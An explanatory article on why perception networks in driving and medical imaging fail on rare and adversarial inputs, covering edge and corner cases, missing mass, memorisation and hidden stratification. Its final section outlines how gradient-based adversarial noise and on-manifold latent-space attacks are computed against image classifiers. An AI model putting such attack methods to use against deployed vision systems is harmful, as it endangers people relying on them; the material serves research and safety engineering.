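# Failures of perception networks on rare and adversarial in-distribution inputs

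## What are in-distribution inputs, edge cases and corner cases?

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into statements about what is in a scene. From a camera image, it might produce a label ("stop sign"), a set of boxes around pedestrians and cars, or a mask that assigns every pixel to road, pavement or sky. Driverless cars use these networks to find other road users, radiologists use them on scans, and aviation companies are developing them to guide aircraft to a runway. Part of their appeal is that nobody has to write rules describing what a pedestrian looks like. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch argued in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) that a person can appear in an image in too many ways for hand-written rules to cover.

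Perception networks can score well in testing and still miss a person in plain view, under conditions their makers built them for. The input may be rare, with nothing quite like it in the training data, or adversarial, meaning that somebody searched for a small change that makes the network err without changing the correct answer. In both cases, much depends on whether the input "belongs" to what the network is for, but "belongs" has at least three meanings, which discussions of the subject often confuse.

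### How engineers train and test a detector

To train a detector that finds pedestrians in images from a car's front camera, engineers record images while driving, and annotators draw a box around every person. Each image x with its annotation y is one example. Statistical learning theory treats every example as an independent draw from a single probability distribution p(x, y), called the training distribution. This distribution covers every street image that the recording could have produced, together with its correct boxes. Nobody knows p, so the engineers have only the examples drawn from it.

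Training is a loop. The network, h, computes boxes for an image. A loss function, l, turns the gap between these boxes and the annotation into a number, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights slightly so that the number falls. The quantity that ought to be small is the expected loss over the whole distribution, or risk:

R(h) = E_p[ l(h(x), y) ]

With p unknown, the engineers minimise the average over their n examples instead:

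R_emp(h) = (1/n) · Σ l(h(x_i), y_i)

They then run the finished network on images they held back and take its average error as the test score. Willers and colleagues note that this score holds on the road only if the training images, the test images and the images in later operation are all independent draws from the same distribution. If engineers worried about a dangerous scene add examples of it to the test set by hand, the set is no longer a random draw, and its average no longer estimates the error rate in service.

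Even when the condition holds, the average says little about any single rare input. Consider a person in dark clothing who is crossing a wet road while the sun stands low ahead of the car. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the road is wet in 10% of the images from some city, that a low sun shines into the camera in 2%, and that a person in dark clothing is on the carriageway in 0.5%. If these were independent of one another, all three would coincide in 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.005 of the images, or 1 in 100,000. (They are probably not independent. Winter brings low sun, wet roads and dark coats together, so the true share could well be higher.)

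Missing the person in every one of these images would lower the share of images a detector gets right by only a thousandth of a percentage point. The test score might not drop at all, because a test set of 10,000 independent images has about a 90% chance of containing no such scene. That chance may be even higher for 10,000 video frames, since consecutive frames are nearly identical and the set may contain far fewer independent scenes.

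### Domain, distribution and sample

Engineers state the conditions in which a system should work in a document called the operational design domain (ODD). In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a component "is specifically designed to function as intended", with restrictions on environment, place or time of day. EASA adds that the ODD should give the range and distribution of each operating parameter. For the pedestrian detector, the ODD might list city streets, wet or dry, from sunrise to sunset. The scene with the person on the wet road meets all of these conditions, so it is inside the ODD.

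Whether the scene is also in the training distribution depends on how the engineers recorded their data. If the cars recorded at all hours of daylight and in all weather, the procedure could have produced this image, so it is in-distribution even if no camera ever captured anything like it. If the cars never recorded in the rain, the same image is out-of-distribution, because the procedure would not have produced it however long it ran.

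The sample is the finite set of images the engineers have. With the figures above, a sample of 100,000 independent images has a 37% chance of containing no dark-clothed person on a wet road under a low sun. The scene is then in the domain and the distribution but missing from the sample. EASA calls data "out of sample" if nobody used them in development, and "out of distribution" if they come from a different distribution than the training data.

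Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, explains the difference with a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In his example, the training data are the results of a million Powerball tickets. The odds of winning the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so a million tickets have only about a 0.3% chance of including a winner. Someone who had only those results might conclude that the lottery has no grand prize. But the grand prize is as much a part of the distribution as any losing ticket, and it is much more important than most of them.

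The written domain and the training distribution can also each include inputs that the other lacks. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues) gives the example of a component for aircraft take-off, whose domain runs from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few data on take-offs below sea level to train a network, so the designers restrict the network to altitudes of zero and up. A take-off at Mach 0.4 and −1,300 feet is then outside the network's domain but inside the component's.

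The document may also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, and the real upper bound in service might turn out to be 0.5. The document might instead omit a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that satisfy every listed parameter but would fall outside the domain if the list were complete. This seems a serious difficulty for street scenes, because a domain that covers weather, light and road type may well leave out what pedestrians wear, which is one of the three things that make the example hard.

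### Counting rare parameters

Given a list of parameters, an edge case is an input inside the domain that is rare because of the value of one parameter, and a corner case is one that is rare because several parameter values occur together. The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *Edge case* (2022) similarly defines an edge case as a "rare but plausible" value of one independent parameter in a scenario, and a corner case as a combination of such values. Other sources also distinguish the two terms by number, but they differ on what they count.

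Under EASA's definitions, an edge case occurs rarely with respect to a given parameter of the domain, and a corner case involves at least two parameters and occurs rarely on all of them. Each value has to be rare by itself, so a rare combination of ordinary values does not qualify. The definition gives no figure for "rarely". Suppose clothing is on the list of parameters and the shares are those assumed above (wet road 10%, low sun 2%, dark-clothed person on the carriageway 0.5%). If rare means below 5%, the sun and the person both qualify, and the scene is a corner case. If it means below 1%, only the person qualifies, and the scene is an edge case. If it means below 0.1%, nothing qualifies, and EASA would label the scene "nominal", although it occurs only once in 100,000 images.

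Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, define the terms differently. They treat corner cases as combinations of normal operating parameters and reserve "edge case" for a rare situation that needs specific attention from designers. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), a collection of definitions from a European platform, repeats this wording. By these definitions, the wet-road scene is a corner case because wet roads, low sun and dark coats are all normal. It is an edge case only if the detector needs special work to handle it.

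In their aeronautical paper, Kaakai and colleagues define edge and corner cases by extreme parameter values rather than by rarity. An edge case lies on the boundary of the domain, where exactly one parameter has its highest or lowest permitted value. They define a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at an extreme, which taken literally would make every edge case a corner case too. They are very unlikely to mean this, since they also describe their categories as disjoint and place the feasible corner cases at the vertices of the domain, where two limits meet in the flight example.

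An extreme value need not be rare. Every take-off begins at a standstill, so Mach 0 is an extreme value that occurs in every flight. Conversely, a scene can be rare without having any parameter at its limit. If the street domain admits any sun elevation from the horizon to the zenith, a scene with the sun five degrees up, a moderately wet road and a darkish coat would count as nominal, even though the glare may be severe. Engineers can read extremes off the specification without collecting any data, but extremes are a poor guide to what the training sample lacks.

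### Classifying by level

Researchers in automated driving have more often sorted corner cases by what is unusual about them. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen et al., 2021) distinguishes five levels, ordered by how hard the corner cases should be to detect. Pixel-level cases are faults in the image itself, such as overexposure or a dead pixel. Domain-level cases are changes in how everything looks, such as snow or a move from the city to the countryside. Object-level cases are unfamiliar objects, such as a bear in a residential street. Scene-level cases are familiar objects in unusual places or numbers, such as a fallen tree on the road or a demonstration. Scenario-level cases are events that unfold over a sequence of images, such as a person stepping out from behind a parked trailer.

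The person on the wet road fits several of these levels. The scheme's examples include a driver blinded by the setting sun at the pixel level and a busy street in rain and darkness at the domain level. If the person is walking along the middle of the road, they are arguably a familiar object in an unusual place, which adds the scene level. If they stepped out suddenly, the scenario level applies too. The scheme works well as a checklist for people recording difficult material, which is partly what its examples were intended for. It is less useful for deciding whether a given image is a corner case at all.

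*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker et al., 2021) extended the scheme of levels from cameras to radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). It also added a "method layer" for corner cases that arise from the learning method or the distribution of the data. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) gives the typical example of a model that reaches its limits because its training data were incomplete. If the detector fails on the wet-road scene for this reason, the scene belongs to the method layer, regardless of what an expert would say about the weather. The vocabulary of levels is still in use, and *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, introduces its subject with it.

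One objection to the levels is that they reflect what people find unusual. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) give the example of traffic jams in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. This literature treats traffic jams as anomalies because they contain an unusual number of cars, but they note that the partly self-driving systems BMW and Daimler sell operate only in traffic jams. For a network trained on data from such a system, an empty road would be the anomaly.

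### Measuring against the data

Koopman's definition depends least on human judgement. He calls anything that the training data under-represent or lack an edge case, whether or not people think it rare, and even if it is common. His examples include winter parkas in summer and high-visibility vests when the recording cars avoided construction sites. Bright yellow clothing is an ordinary sight, but his team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people wearing it, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks.

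This view has a good technical basis. Willers and colleagues observe that people describe a scene by its weather, objects and light, while a network computes with pixel values. Engineers therefore cannot reliably predict which scenes will be unusual for the network. An ordinary picture of a person in a grey coat may be further from anything in the training data than a picture of a bear.

Koopman also holds that a vehicle that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has by definition met an edge case. The wet-road scene is then an edge case if the detector misses the person, but an identical scene that the detector handles may not be. This definition is useful against companies that excuse an incident as a freak event, which seems to be much of his purpose. As an explanation it is circular, because "the network failed because it met an edge case" would be true of every failure. It also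 includes errors with other causes, such as wrongly drawn annotation boxes or motion blur that leaves too little in the image for any detector to find.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann give the idea a formula. A new input x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_D is the empirical distribution of the data that the engineers have collected. A *semantic* corner case brings an unfamiliar object, or an unfamiliar variant of a familiar one, into an otherwise ordinary image. A *covariate* corner case changes the whole image, as fog does, while the objects in it stay familiar. The wet-road scene could be either, depending on whether the data lack the dark-clothed figure or the glare. Once engineers add enough such images, it stops being a corner case. (The three authors also built a method for recognising such inputs.)

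Taken strictly, the formula's empirical distribution gives a probability of 1/n to each stored image and zero to everything else, so every new photograph, however ordinary, would be a corner case. "Approximately zero" has a meaning only once someone has decided how similar two images must be for one to raise the probability of the other. Schmidt and colleagues presuppose such a decision when they speak of regions of low density. Much of the difficulty of the subject lies in making this decision well, because similarity to a human eye can differ from similarity in a network's internal representation.

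### Rare, or outside the distribution?

Definitions differ on whether rare conditions are in-distribution, and this affects almost everything one might do about these failures. Some researchers count them as out-of-distribution. Schmidt and colleagues do so for weather that is missing from the training data, and use out-of-distribution detection methods to find it. Breitenstein and colleagues similarly classify snow, rain and darkness as "domain shift". EASA, by contrast, lists edge and corner cases separately from out-of-distribution cases, and defines them by the low representation of some value *in the distribution*, which makes them thinly populated parts of it. Koopman allows for both. Frozen roads are out-of-distribution for a system trained only on wet and dry ones, but a dry road with an oil spill may be part of the distribution and simply too rare to have appeared in the data.

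The difference is partly one of terminology. Schmidt and colleagues measure against the stored data, while Koopman's rare events are measured against the world that the data should represent, so the same scene can have almost no probability by the first standard and a small but meaningful probability by the second. The classification still affects how to interpret the test score and whether to look for a filter. If the wet-road scene is out-of-distribution, the test score has no bearing on it, and it makes sense to look for a filter that recognises foreign inputs. If the scene is in-distribution, the test score estimates an average that already includes such scenes, weighted at 1 in 100,000. A network can then score well and still miss a pedestrian, and a filter for foreign inputs may not flag the scene.

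The sample alone cannot show whether a scene is missing by chance or because the recording procedure could never produce it. A procedure that could never produce the scene would always leave it out of 100,000 images, but one that produces it at the assumed rate would also leave it out 37% of the time. Engineers have to decide between the two from what they know about how they collected the data. Defining in-distribution inputs by what the procedure could have produced, rather than what it did produce, seems better because it separates bad luck in sampling from a gap in the recording plan.

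### From a misreading to harm

Willers and colleagues describe how a missed pedestrian can lead to an accident, using terms from ISO PAS 21448, a standards document on hazards that arise even though no part is broken. The first step is a functional insufficiency, a limit of the intended function. In the example, the camera works and the software runs as written, but the network approximates the training distribution badly for dark figures against glare. This may have no effect for a long time, until a triggering condition (a "triggering event" in their paper) exposes it, here a wet road, low sun and a dark coat in one image. The network then wrongly outputs no box for the person. The automatic emergency brake acts on boxes, so it does not engage, which is the unsafe action. Harm follows if the car and the person reach the same spot and nothing else intervenes.

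When a detector misses a person in one image, the vehicle often has another chance to detect them. It may have a second sensor, such as a radar, that reports an obstacle, or the detector may find the person a few images later. How much this helps depends on whether these chances fail together. For example, glare that lasts for several seconds also spoils the images that follow.

The danger of a missed detection depends heavily on distance. Willers and colleagues imagine a car at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to cover that distance, and the detector will process hundreds more images in that time. If the person is 10 metres ahead, the car arrives in 1.2 seconds. Common metrics such as the false negative rate or mean average precision count each miss once in either case. Willers and colleagues conclude that these metrics understate a detector's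 safety, since harmless misses lower its score. The metrics can also overstate safety. Two detectors that each find 990 of 1,000 people have the same 99% detection rate, even if one misses ten people far away and the other misses ten people directly in front of the car.

A later refinement of the method layer that Heidecker and colleagues introduced makes this difference part of what a corner case is. It multiplies the loss by a weight w for how much the input matters to the task, given a context c that can include the distance to the object or the domain of use. For a classifier, x is a corner case if

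Σ_y w(x, y, c) · l(ŷ, y) · p(y | x) > τ

where the sum runs over the possible correct answers y, ŷ is the answer with the lowest expected loss, and τ is a threshold that the engineers choose. Suppose the probability that the image contains a person is 0.1, so that the best single answer is "no person", and that a wrong answer costs 1. The expected loss is 0.1. With a weight of 20 for a spot just ahead of the car the result is 2, and with a weight of 1 for a spot 500 metres away it is 0.1. At a threshold of 1, the dark figure on the wet road is a corner case when it is close and ordinary data when it is far off.

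Whether a scene counts as a corner case depends on which probability goes into the sum. The definition uses p(y | x), the true probability of each answer given the image. If any human would find the person in the image, the true probability is close to 1, the best possible predictor finds the person too, and the weighted loss is close to zero. The scene would then not be a corner case, even though the actual detector misses the person. In practice, engineers would have to use a model's estimate, and Willers and colleagues report that the usual classification networks tend to be overconfident. If the detector's estimate for "person" is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the weighted loss for the figure just ahead of the car drops from 2 to 0.02, far below the threshold.

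## Why do networks fail on rare inputs from the distribution they were trained on?

A detector may miss the dark-clothed person on the wet road simply because its training images contained nobody like them. If a kind of input has probability p, one independent sample belongs to some other kind with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all miss the kind with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

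The approximation is very close when p is small, and it depends only on pN, the number of times the kind should appear on average. A kind that should appear once, like the wet-road scene in 100,000 images, has a 37% chance of being absent. The chance is 5% for a kind that should appear three times and 90% for one that should appear 0.1 times.

### How much of the distribution is missing

Each kind of rare input seldom occurs, but there are a great many kinds. Willers and colleagues describe the "long-tail problem" of automated driving as an enormous number of improbable scenarios, too many to capture by chance in a feasible amount of driving.

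Suppose that 90% of street images belong to common kinds, which any large sample contains many times over. The other 10% belong to 100,000 rare kinds, each with a probability of one in a million. After a million independent samples, each rare kind has a 37% chance of being unseen, so about 36,800 kinds are missing. Their total probability, called the missing mass, is 36,800 × 0.000001, or about 3.7%. About one future input in 27 therefore belongs to a kind that the training data never contained.

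In practice, engineers know neither the probabilities nor the number of kinds. They can still estimate the missing mass from the sample with a formula named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / N

In the example, a rare kind appears exactly once with probability N · p · (1 − p)^(N−1), which is again about 37%. So about 36,800 kinds appear once, and dividing by the million samples gives the same 3.7%. The agreement does not depend on these particular numbers. With two million samples, 13.5% of the rare kinds are unseen, for a missing mass of 1.35%. Another 27% of the rare kinds, or 27,000, appear once, and dividing by two million also gives 1.35%.

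This works because, when one sample is removed from the data at random, its kind is missing from the rest exactly when that kind had appeared only once. The share of samples that are the only one of their kind therefore estimates how often a fresh sample would be of a kind not found among N − 1 others.

The estimate again depends on how alike two images must be to count as the same kind. It is 100% if every image is its own kind, and probably zero if engineers sort only by "dry", "wet" and "snow". The estimate is also only a total, so it doesn't show which kinds are missing.

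It also requires independent samples, and consecutive video frames are not independent. Willers and colleagues point out that developers also record at the same places several times. Suppose a camera takes ten frames per second and the scene changes completely every ten seconds. A million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, then contain only 10,000 independent scenes. With N = 10,000, 99% of the rare kinds are missing from the training data, and 9.9% of future inputs belong to one of these missing kinds.

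If we counted frames, the Good-Turing estimate of this gap would be zero, because each rare kind that the car met fills about 100 consecutive frames, so none appears exactly once. Counting scenes gives about 990 kinds seen once among 10,000 scenes, and so the correct estimate of 9.9%.

### What a network can learn from one example

Many rare kinds will be in the data once or twice. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman analysed what a learning algorithm has to do with them. His theory makes four assumptions:

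- Each class is a mixture of distinct subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species in close-up, in foliage and against the sky.
- The algorithm does not know in advance how frequent any given subpopulation is.
- All members of a subpopulation have the same label, and for many subpopulations the algorithm cannot work out this label from the others.
- The algorithm's answer for one example tends to carry over to the rest of its subpopulation. Feldman calls this "coupling".

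When the coupling is perfect, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of once-seen examples that the algorithm gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared once in the sample. If α is the frequency of a subpopulation chosen at random, then

τ₁ = E[α² (1 − α)^(N−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(N−1)]

An algorithm that gets an example wrong after seeing it only once in training also tends to get every future input of the same kind wrong, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of such inputs.

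Feldman considers 50,000 samples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the algorithm fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its error. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that does not fit these single samples well has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible algorithm.

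The best possible algorithm still errs on about 15% of inputs, and all of that error comes from subpopulations absent from the training data. By the Good-Turing argument, these subpopulations make up 17% of inputs. The algorithm can only guess among ten classes on them, so it is wrong nine times out of ten, which gives 0.17 × 0.9 ≈ 15%.

An algorithm has to memorise an example it sees only once to fit it, if the label does not follow from the other data. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the algorithm labels a training example correctly when the example is in the training data, minus the same probability when it is left out. A single example could come from a subpopulation with a frequency of around 1/N, which is worth learning, or from one so rare that it will hardly ever recur. The algorithm cannot tell the two apart from the sample, so its best strategy is to memorise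 both, and often mislabelled examples as well. Feldman also shows that failing to memorise adds negligible error unless enough of the distribution has frequencies near 1/N, even if a large share of the samples appear only once.

Anything that limits memorisation therefore reduces accuracy most on rare subpopulations. Feldman mentions model compression, which engineers may need to run a network on a vehicle's computer, as one such technique.

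How well the theory describes street scenes depends mostly on its assumption about labels. A network that has seen people in grey coats has some evidence about people in dark coats, but in Feldman's model it may have none. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also describes it as unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

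### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on standard image collections. For ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training images. They gave each image a memorisation score by comparing the networks trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

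More specifically, the theory predicts that many test images should depend on a single training image. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 ImageNet test images (2.9% of the test set) whose accuracy depended substantially on particular memorised training images, and 1,298 of these depended on only one. They also removed the influential training images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and retrained. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, almost entirely because accuracy on the 888 test images that depended on the removed images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

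This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. The strongest dependencies were nearly always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Such pairs are common in image collections, partly for the same reason that consecutive video frames are alike, and a car in service would benefit from them much less. (Over 80% of the dependencies were weaker than this, and most of those linked images that looked alike but came from different series.)

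More recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether memorisation helps. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image an additional random label and trained a small extra layer to predict it from the network's internal representation. The random label is unrelated to the image's content, so the layer can succeed only if the representation still identifies the individual image. They then penalised the network whenever the layer succeeded. Suppressing memorisation this way raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, where training accuracy stayed the same.

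Becker and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how well the training data sample the distribution, and that memorisation helps where the sample is thin. This fits Feldman's theory, but the two experiments also used different types of network, so the dataset may not fully explain the difference. A network can also have a higher average but do worse on rare subpopulations, because they contribute so little to the average.

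### Cues that work in the common cases

A network may learn the wrong cue even from a kind of input that is well represented in its training data. Willers and colleagues note that current networks learn correlations in their data rather than causal relationships. Training reinforces any correlation that lowers the average loss, and a cue can lower it a great deal while failing completely on a small group of inputs.

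Training on average loss can favour a rule that fails on every example of a rare case. Suppose a million training images each contain one person, and a network could learn either of two rules for detecting that person. The pavement rule detects upright figures with pavement under their feet, and misses only the 100 people who are walking on the carriageway. The body rule detects the shape of the body and misses 200 people, most of them far away and scattered across all kinds of scene. Training favours the pavement rule because its error rate is 0.01%, compared with 0.02% for the body rule, even though it misses every person in the path of the car.

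Training a real network is not a choice between two such simple rules, but the example shows why a network can fail on a rare group even when the training algorithm has done what it was designed to do and found the lower average loss. Schmidt and colleagues make the related point that familiar objects in unusual places may behave like unknown objects for a network that uses location as a cue, but are not corner cases for one whose output does not depend on location.

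A large network could also adopt the pavement rule and memorise the 100 exceptions, which would bring its training error to zero. Feldman assumes a coupling between memorising such exceptions and finding the next person on the carriageway. That coupling holds if the network memorised something that people on carriageways have in common, but not if it memorised a parked van in one image and a shop sign in another.

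### Subgroups hidden inside a label

The best-known evidence of such failures comes from medical imaging. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies labels that cover several visibly different groups of cases. For example, "lung cancer" covers both solid and partly solid tumours. When a dataset contains such groups but nobody has labelled them, which the paper calls "hidden stratification", a good overall score can hide a bad result on one of them.

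One example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed an existing network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain, and found that 80% did.

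The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. (The three figures probably don't use the same images, because the overall value would then be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91.) Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the network performed worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

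Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the gap to the network using the drain as a shortcut. This is plausible because a drain is easy to see and strongly associated with the label. However, comparing two groups of patients does not isolate the effect of the drain. The researchers expected the labels to be more accurate for images with a drain, and the collapses that doctors treat may also be larger and easier to see. Editing the drain out of an image and checking whether the network's score falls would be a cleaner test.

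The other datasets show that rarity is only one of several causes. In a set of pelvic X-rays, a network found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 that were hard to see. It missed only about four of those 38. The network did better on the rarest group, 29 fractures just below the hip, finding 95.7% of them.

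A network trained to classify bone and joint X-rays as "normal" or "abnormal" did worst on a common condition. Degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, but the network's AUC on it was only 0.76, compared with 0.98 on metal hardware, which made up 11%. Degenerative disease is visually subtle, and only 60% of these cases were originally labelled abnormal, so the network learned from many wrong labels.

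### Finding the failing groups automatically

In all of these cases, a radiologist had to define the groups or notice a pattern in the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method. They used a standard algorithm to cluster the test images by the network's internal representation just before the final output, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. For the bone and joint X-rays, the clusters barely differed in how often they showed hardware or degenerative disease, so the method would not have revealed the problem.

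*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives one reason clustering can fail. Training pushes a network to ignore differences that do not matter for the label, such as how a hospital took the image. If these differences cause errors, the representation used for clustering may no longer contain traces of them. The paper therefore looks for these traces in the spectral domain, where a signal is described by its frequencies.

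Feldman and Zhang found similar evidence when they tried to save computing time by training only the last layer of their CIFAR-100 networks, on top of a fixed representation from a network trained on all the images. The number of training images with a memorisation score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. In the fixed representation, the unusual images already lay close to ordinary images of their class, so clustering would have had little chance of separating them.

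Hospitals often do not record the information that would define a failing group, such as whether an image shows a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method for identifying relevant subgroups when this information is incomplete or absent. CAPRA is meant to complement training methods that minimise the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, because those methods usually require the groups to be specified.

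Automatic discovery helps little with the rarest inputs, because it can only find a failing group that is in the data it searches. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images. If a kind of input appears once in a million images, it would take about 100 million independent images to collect that many examples. Automatic discovery seems most useful for groups like the collapsed lungs without a drain, which are common enough to be in the test set but have no separate label.

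### Unseen but read correctly, seen but misread

Missing mass is not an error rate. If M is the missing mass, the network's error rate is

M · e_unseen + (1 − M) · e_seen

where e_unseen and e_seen are its error rates on kinds that are absent from the training data and kinds that are present. Take M = 3.7% and e_seen = 1%. If the network misreads half of all inputs of unseen kinds, these cause about two thirds of its errors. If it misreads only 5% of them, about five sixths of its errors are on kinds it has already seen.

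Networks probably often handle unseen kinds of input correctly. A coat in a shade absent from the training images is technically a new kind of input, but it should cause no trouble. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) accordingly treats atypicality, rather than low frequency alone, as the defining feature of long-tailed data.

A network may also be able to combine things it has seen separately. Zhou, Ma and Ge prove in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) that seeing each feature only once can be enough for a linear model to handle new combinations of features. They also trained networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest in the training data, and tested them on combinations that included a 9, most of which had never occurred in training. A network that processed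 each digit separately before adding did well, but one that took all three images as a single input did much worse.

The wet-road scene combines a wet road, low sun and a dark coat, each of which is fairly common. If a detector can combine them, the training data may not need to contain all three at once. But the digits in the experiment sat side by side and did not affect one another, whereas glare from a wet road changes the pixels that show the coat. Detectors also usually process the whole image together, the arrangement that did worse in the experiment. The experiment shows that composition is possible and depends on the network's design, but it is weak evidence that a pedestrian detector would manage it.

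Errors on familiar kinds of input are easier to demonstrate, and degenerative joint disease is a clear example. In a survey of safety monitors for perception, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress that in-distribution data can be unsafe and out-of-distribution data can be safe.

Knowing e_unseen would settle how much rarity matters. Engineers could in principle estimate it by removing from the training data each kind that appears exactly once, retraining the network and testing it on the removed example. This is the "left out" half of Feldman's memorisation score, restricted to kinds seen once. Training on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did, would reduce the computation enough to make the estimate practical for a small network.

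## Can an adversarial input lie inside the training distribution?

Random testing will almost never find an input that somebody would have to search for. The usual adversarial input is an ordinary image with a little engineered noise that people barely notice, but a network that classifies the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first reporting such inputs for deep networks and mention later attacks on commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision.

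To find one, an attacker turns the training procedure around, leaving the network's weights alone and changing the image to raise the loss. For an image x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the noise δ that solves

maximise l(h(x + δ), y), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The attacker computes how the loss depends on each pixel, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change larger than ε, and repeats until the predicted label changes. Stutz and colleagues ran up to 40 such steps with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Noise that large would be obvious in a photograph, but it leaves a black-and-white letter easy to read.

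*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions of a successful attack. Let h(x) be the network's output for an image x, c(x) the correct label, and x' the altered image. The attack succeeds if the output changes, h(x') ≠ h(x), if it differs from the original image's correct label, h(x') ≠ c(x), or if it is wrong for the altered image, h(x') ≠ c(x'). These definitions agree if the network classifies x correctly and the change is too small to alter the correct label. A network that never errs has no adversarial inputs under the third definition, but it can have them under the first two if images with different correct labels lie close together.

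### Why engineered noise usually leaves the distribution

A recording procedure can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays. Researchers often picture these images as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all arrays. In EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, some background pixels have the same value in every image. An attack that brightens one of these pixels creates an image outside the distribution.

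Stutz and colleagues measured how far adversarial images lie from this manifold. They built a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Because they had written the generating procedure, they could take an adversarial image and search for the nearest image the procedure could produce. This was almost always the original test image. The noise therefore pointed away from the manifold at nearly a right angle, and none of it amounted to a slight rotation or change of size. They found the same result on EMNIST using a cruder approximation of the manifold.

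Geometry explains part of this. Six numbers control how each letter is transformed, but the image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. On average, a random direction in pixel space has 6/784 of its squared length, or less than 1%, along the six directions that stay on the manifold. The attacker's direction isn't random, but nothing in the objective keeps it on the manifold.

The argument is a little weaker for photographs of streets. Every camera adds random noise, so hardly any pattern of small changes has a probability of exactly zero. But the chance that this noise would produce one particular pattern across a very large number of pixels is negligible, so the usual adversarial photograph is almost certainly out-of-distribution.

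### Searching along a learned model of the data

An in-distribution adversarial input has to meet a stricter standard. Stutz and colleagues require that the altered image x̃ stays on the manifold, that the network misreads it, and that its original label is still the most probable one:

h(x̃) ≠ y, while p(y | x̃) > p(y' | x̃) for every other label y'

Here p is the true data distribution. The last condition matters because an unconstrained search along the manifold could gradually turn a 5 into a 6, and a network that then outputs "6" would be correct.

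For real datasets nobody knows the manifold, so Stutz and colleagues trained two further networks to approximate it. An encoder compresses an image into a code z of ten numbers, and a decoder turns such a code back into an image. They trained a separate pair for each class, so that the decoder for the digit 8 should only produce 8s. The attacker then changes the code instead of the pixels:

maximise l(h(dec(z + ζ)), y), with |ζ_j| ≤ 0.3 for every number j in the code

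This search succeeded, although such errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial inputs. The changes were meaningful, such as an 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar.

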